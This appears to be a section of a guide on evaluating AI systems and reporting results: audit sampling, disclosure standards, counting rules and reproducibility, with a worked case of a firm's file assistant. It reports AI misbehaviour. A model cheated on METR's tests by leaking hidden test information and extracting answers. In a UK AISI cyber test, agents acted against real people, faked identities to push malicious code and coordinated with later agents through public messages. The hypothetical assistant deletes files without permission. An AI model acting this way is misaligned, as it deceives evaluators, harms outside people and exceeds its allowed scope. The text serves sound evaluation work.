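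Their experiments show why that condition matters. In one, they planted weaknesses in simulated answers to science questions and ran each method 100 times. An auditor who already knew the weak spot could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed it, and the statistical result was then correct, but only in showing that a faulty system had passed a weak audit. In another experiment, a language model extracted social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but from 58% to 100% of the time across the 28 kinds of information. With the threshold at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the kinds with the lowest agreement.

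These experiments counted only failure modes that covered at least 5% of cases. Assistant B's harmful cases make up 2%, so an audit with the same threshold could pass B and still be correct by its own criterion. A tester who wants to detect failures as rare as B's would have to set a lower threshold and expect to need more cases.

*Sequential fairness auditing with limited output access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a similar method for auditors who can only send queries. The method builds a stated tolerance into a sequential test of whether a system treats groups fairly.

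### What evaluators have to disclose

Several bodies have proposed rules for reporting evaluations. They address different people, and none covers everything that the firm's tester should report.

| Document | Addressed to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues | Auditors with access to confidential information | Scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, with the conditions under which findings lapse |
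| AI 800-2, a draft from NIST | Staff who run automated benchmarks | Test settings, uncertainty, results for individual items and qualified claims |
| AEF-1 | Independent evaluators of developers' systems | Minimum conditions for the evaluator's work |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers who sign it | "Appropriate" access for outside evaluators |

Brundage and colleagues focus on how much trust a report deserves, and define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, though nobody can do this yet. Under their proposals, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Outsiders might receive a summary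 or a redacted version.

The AI 800-2 draft deals more with statistics. NIST announced this initial public draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March, so the final wording may differ. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It suggests reporting results for each item as well as averages, and it lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to also report the variance between runs of each task and the severity of failures. They want claims to distinguish an assistant that works under supervision from one that works alone, because 90% accuracy may be enough only with supervision.

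AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent evaluation organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites it under its full title, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". The standard therefore concerns the terms on which evaluators work, which are hard to check from outside. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects, but the contracts were not public, so it had to judge access and independence by outward signs.

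The EU code leaves "appropriate" access largely undefined, so a developer and an evaluator could both follow it and still disagree about what the evaluator should see.

More specialised guidance fills some of the gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form for recording the context of an audit rather than the properties of the system. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible, so that readers can judge an evaluation's limits and other evaluators can repeat it. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute makes an exception for dangerous details, such as working attacks. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives practical advice to outside evaluators. It excludes red teaming, interpreting results and evaluating agents, although it says that many of its practices also apply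 to agents. The tester can't rely on that document alone, because a file assistant is an agent and the firm's plan includes a search for failures.

### One model, three time horizons

A report can disclose a lot without giving readers a usable number. In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

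The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It calculated the time horizon under three rules.

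| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model behaviour. For a smaller example, suppose a model honestly completes 70 of 100 tasks, fails ten and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as failure, 70/80 = 87.5% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 90% if cheating counts as success.

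Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job as asked, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets past the checks. Leaving the tasks out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

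METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but makes clear that it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, not on its own measurement. It also warns that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

The post also discloses that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its text. METR says it understood this review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

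The firm's tester can avoid getting three answers by choosing a rule for counting failures in advance. Under the plan, a run should count as a failure if the assistant deletes a file and then alters the record the tester uses for comparison. The report should also give the number of such runs, so that readers who prefer another rule can apply it.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

A simple count of bad behaviour can produce several rates. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The institute ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs.

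| What the evaluator counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 19 in 122 | 0.16 |
| Runs with at least one action | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| The same, for Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| The same, for GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| The same, for the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

Dividing the 19 actions by 122 and reporting that "16% of runs" went wrong nearly doubles the true share, because it treats each action as if it came from a separate run. Most of the 19 belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are closer to one long incident than to 19 independent ones.

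The figure of 8.2% is correct for these 122 runs, but it depends on how many runs each model had. If all seven models had had the same number of runs, and each had kept its own failure rate, the overall figure would have been 3.4%. The rates for single models are more useful, though still imprecise. The exact 95% interval for nine failures in 43 runs is 10% to 36%. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

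These intervals also assume that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one did. A tester can prevent this by giving each run a fresh, closed environment, but these agents had access to the open internet.

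The conditions were also unusual. UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's scope. The institute says the prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions also acted outside their scope. It claims only that the behaviour was possible and doesn't claim to know how likely it is elsewhere.

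### A report on the firm's assistant

Suppose the firm's assistant turns out to be C. It deletes files whenever it never has to ask for permission and is also working from a summary of its history. Only one office, Office 17, uses both settings. The 1,000 runs might produce these results:

| Part of the work | Runs | Runs with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Random June jobs at Office 17 | 10 | 10 |
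| Random June jobs at the other 49 offices | 490 | 0 |
| Nine set-ups: the one with both settings | 20 | 20 |
| Nine set-ups: the other eight | 160 | 0 |
| Three failed jobs, same set-up | 60 | 60 |
| The same jobs, permissions or history changed | 30 | 0 |
| The same jobs, tools or time limit changed | 30 | 30 |
| Search, in a set-up that asks before deleting | 200 | 0 |

Only the 500 random jobs can give a deletion rate for ordinary use. The tester should not add up the last column to get an overall rate. The total is 120 deletions in 1,000 runs, but this 12% doesn't apply to any population, because the tester chose many of the runs for being likely to fail.

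The conclusion of the report could read as follows:

> The assistant deleted files without permission in 10 of 500 jobs drawn at random from June's work at all 50 offices (2.0%, 95% interval 1.0% to 3.6%). This does not support the claim that it does so in fewer than 1% of jobs. All ten deletions happened at Office 17, where the assistant is set never to ask before deleting and to work from a summary of its history. In reruns, changing either setting stopped the deletions. The assistant deleted between 3 and 212 files in each of the ten jobs, and the nightly backup contained all of them. The tester also tried ten ways of provoking a deletion, 20 times each, and none succeeded. A more persistent attacker might succeed. These findings apply only to the model version and settings listed in the appendix.

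The interval in that paragraph is, if anything, too wide. It was calculated as if the 500 jobs were one random sample, but the tester visited every office, so Office 17 was certain to be included.

The partners will probably ask whether the other 49 offices can carry on. None of their 490 jobs led to a deletion, which by the usual calculation gives an upper bound of 0.61% on the deletion rate. However, the tester excluded Office 17 only after seeing the results, and removing whatever failed always leaves a clean record. The reruns give an independent reason to exclude it, so the figure is a reasonable guide. For firmer evidence, the firm can change the settings at Office 17 and have the tester run six new random jobs at each of the 50 offices. If none of those 300 jobs leads to a deletion, that will support the original claim for the whole firm.

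### What a second evaluator must match

A second evaluator who wants to check the 2.0% has to repeat the procedure, though not the individual runs. They need to match:

- the model version, the harness and each office's settings
- the population of jobs and the way of drawing them, including ten from every office
- the definition of a deletion and the treatment of crashed runs
- the number of runs and the rule for stopping.

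They should use new seeds and draw new jobs. Replaying the same runs would show only that the original tester recorded them correctly.

Evaluators can easily overlook how they draw jobs. Suppose the second evaluator picks 20 offices at random and runs 25 jobs at each, which also makes 500 jobs. There is a 60% chance that Office 17 is not among the 20, in which case the evaluator will report no deletions. If Office 17 is included, they will find 25 deletions and report 5%. They cannot get 2% with this method, even if they do everything else correctly.

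If the model belongs to an outside provider, the evaluator also needs to know whether it has changed. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents an anytime-valid test that compares new outputs with those of the original model. Given enough outputs, the test will detect a change in the behaviour that the evaluator measures, while limiting the risk of a false alarm. The original tester can make this comparison possible by storing a set of prompts and answers with the report.

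How closely the two counts should agree depends on the assistant. For C, a second evaluator who follows the same plan should find exactly ten deletions, all at Office 17. For A, the difference between two counts from 500 runs has a standard deviation of about 4.4 from chance alone, so finding 6 deletions in one test and 14 in the other would not be a contradiction.

Searches for attacks are harder to repeat because their results depend on the people who carry them out. A confirmed attack is easy to check if the evaluator receives the exact input, which the tester may have to share in confidence. A search that found nothing can't be checked this way. A second team with the same access and 200 attempts of its own may also find nothing. If it succeeds even once, the assistant is vulnerable, even though the first team reported its result accurately.
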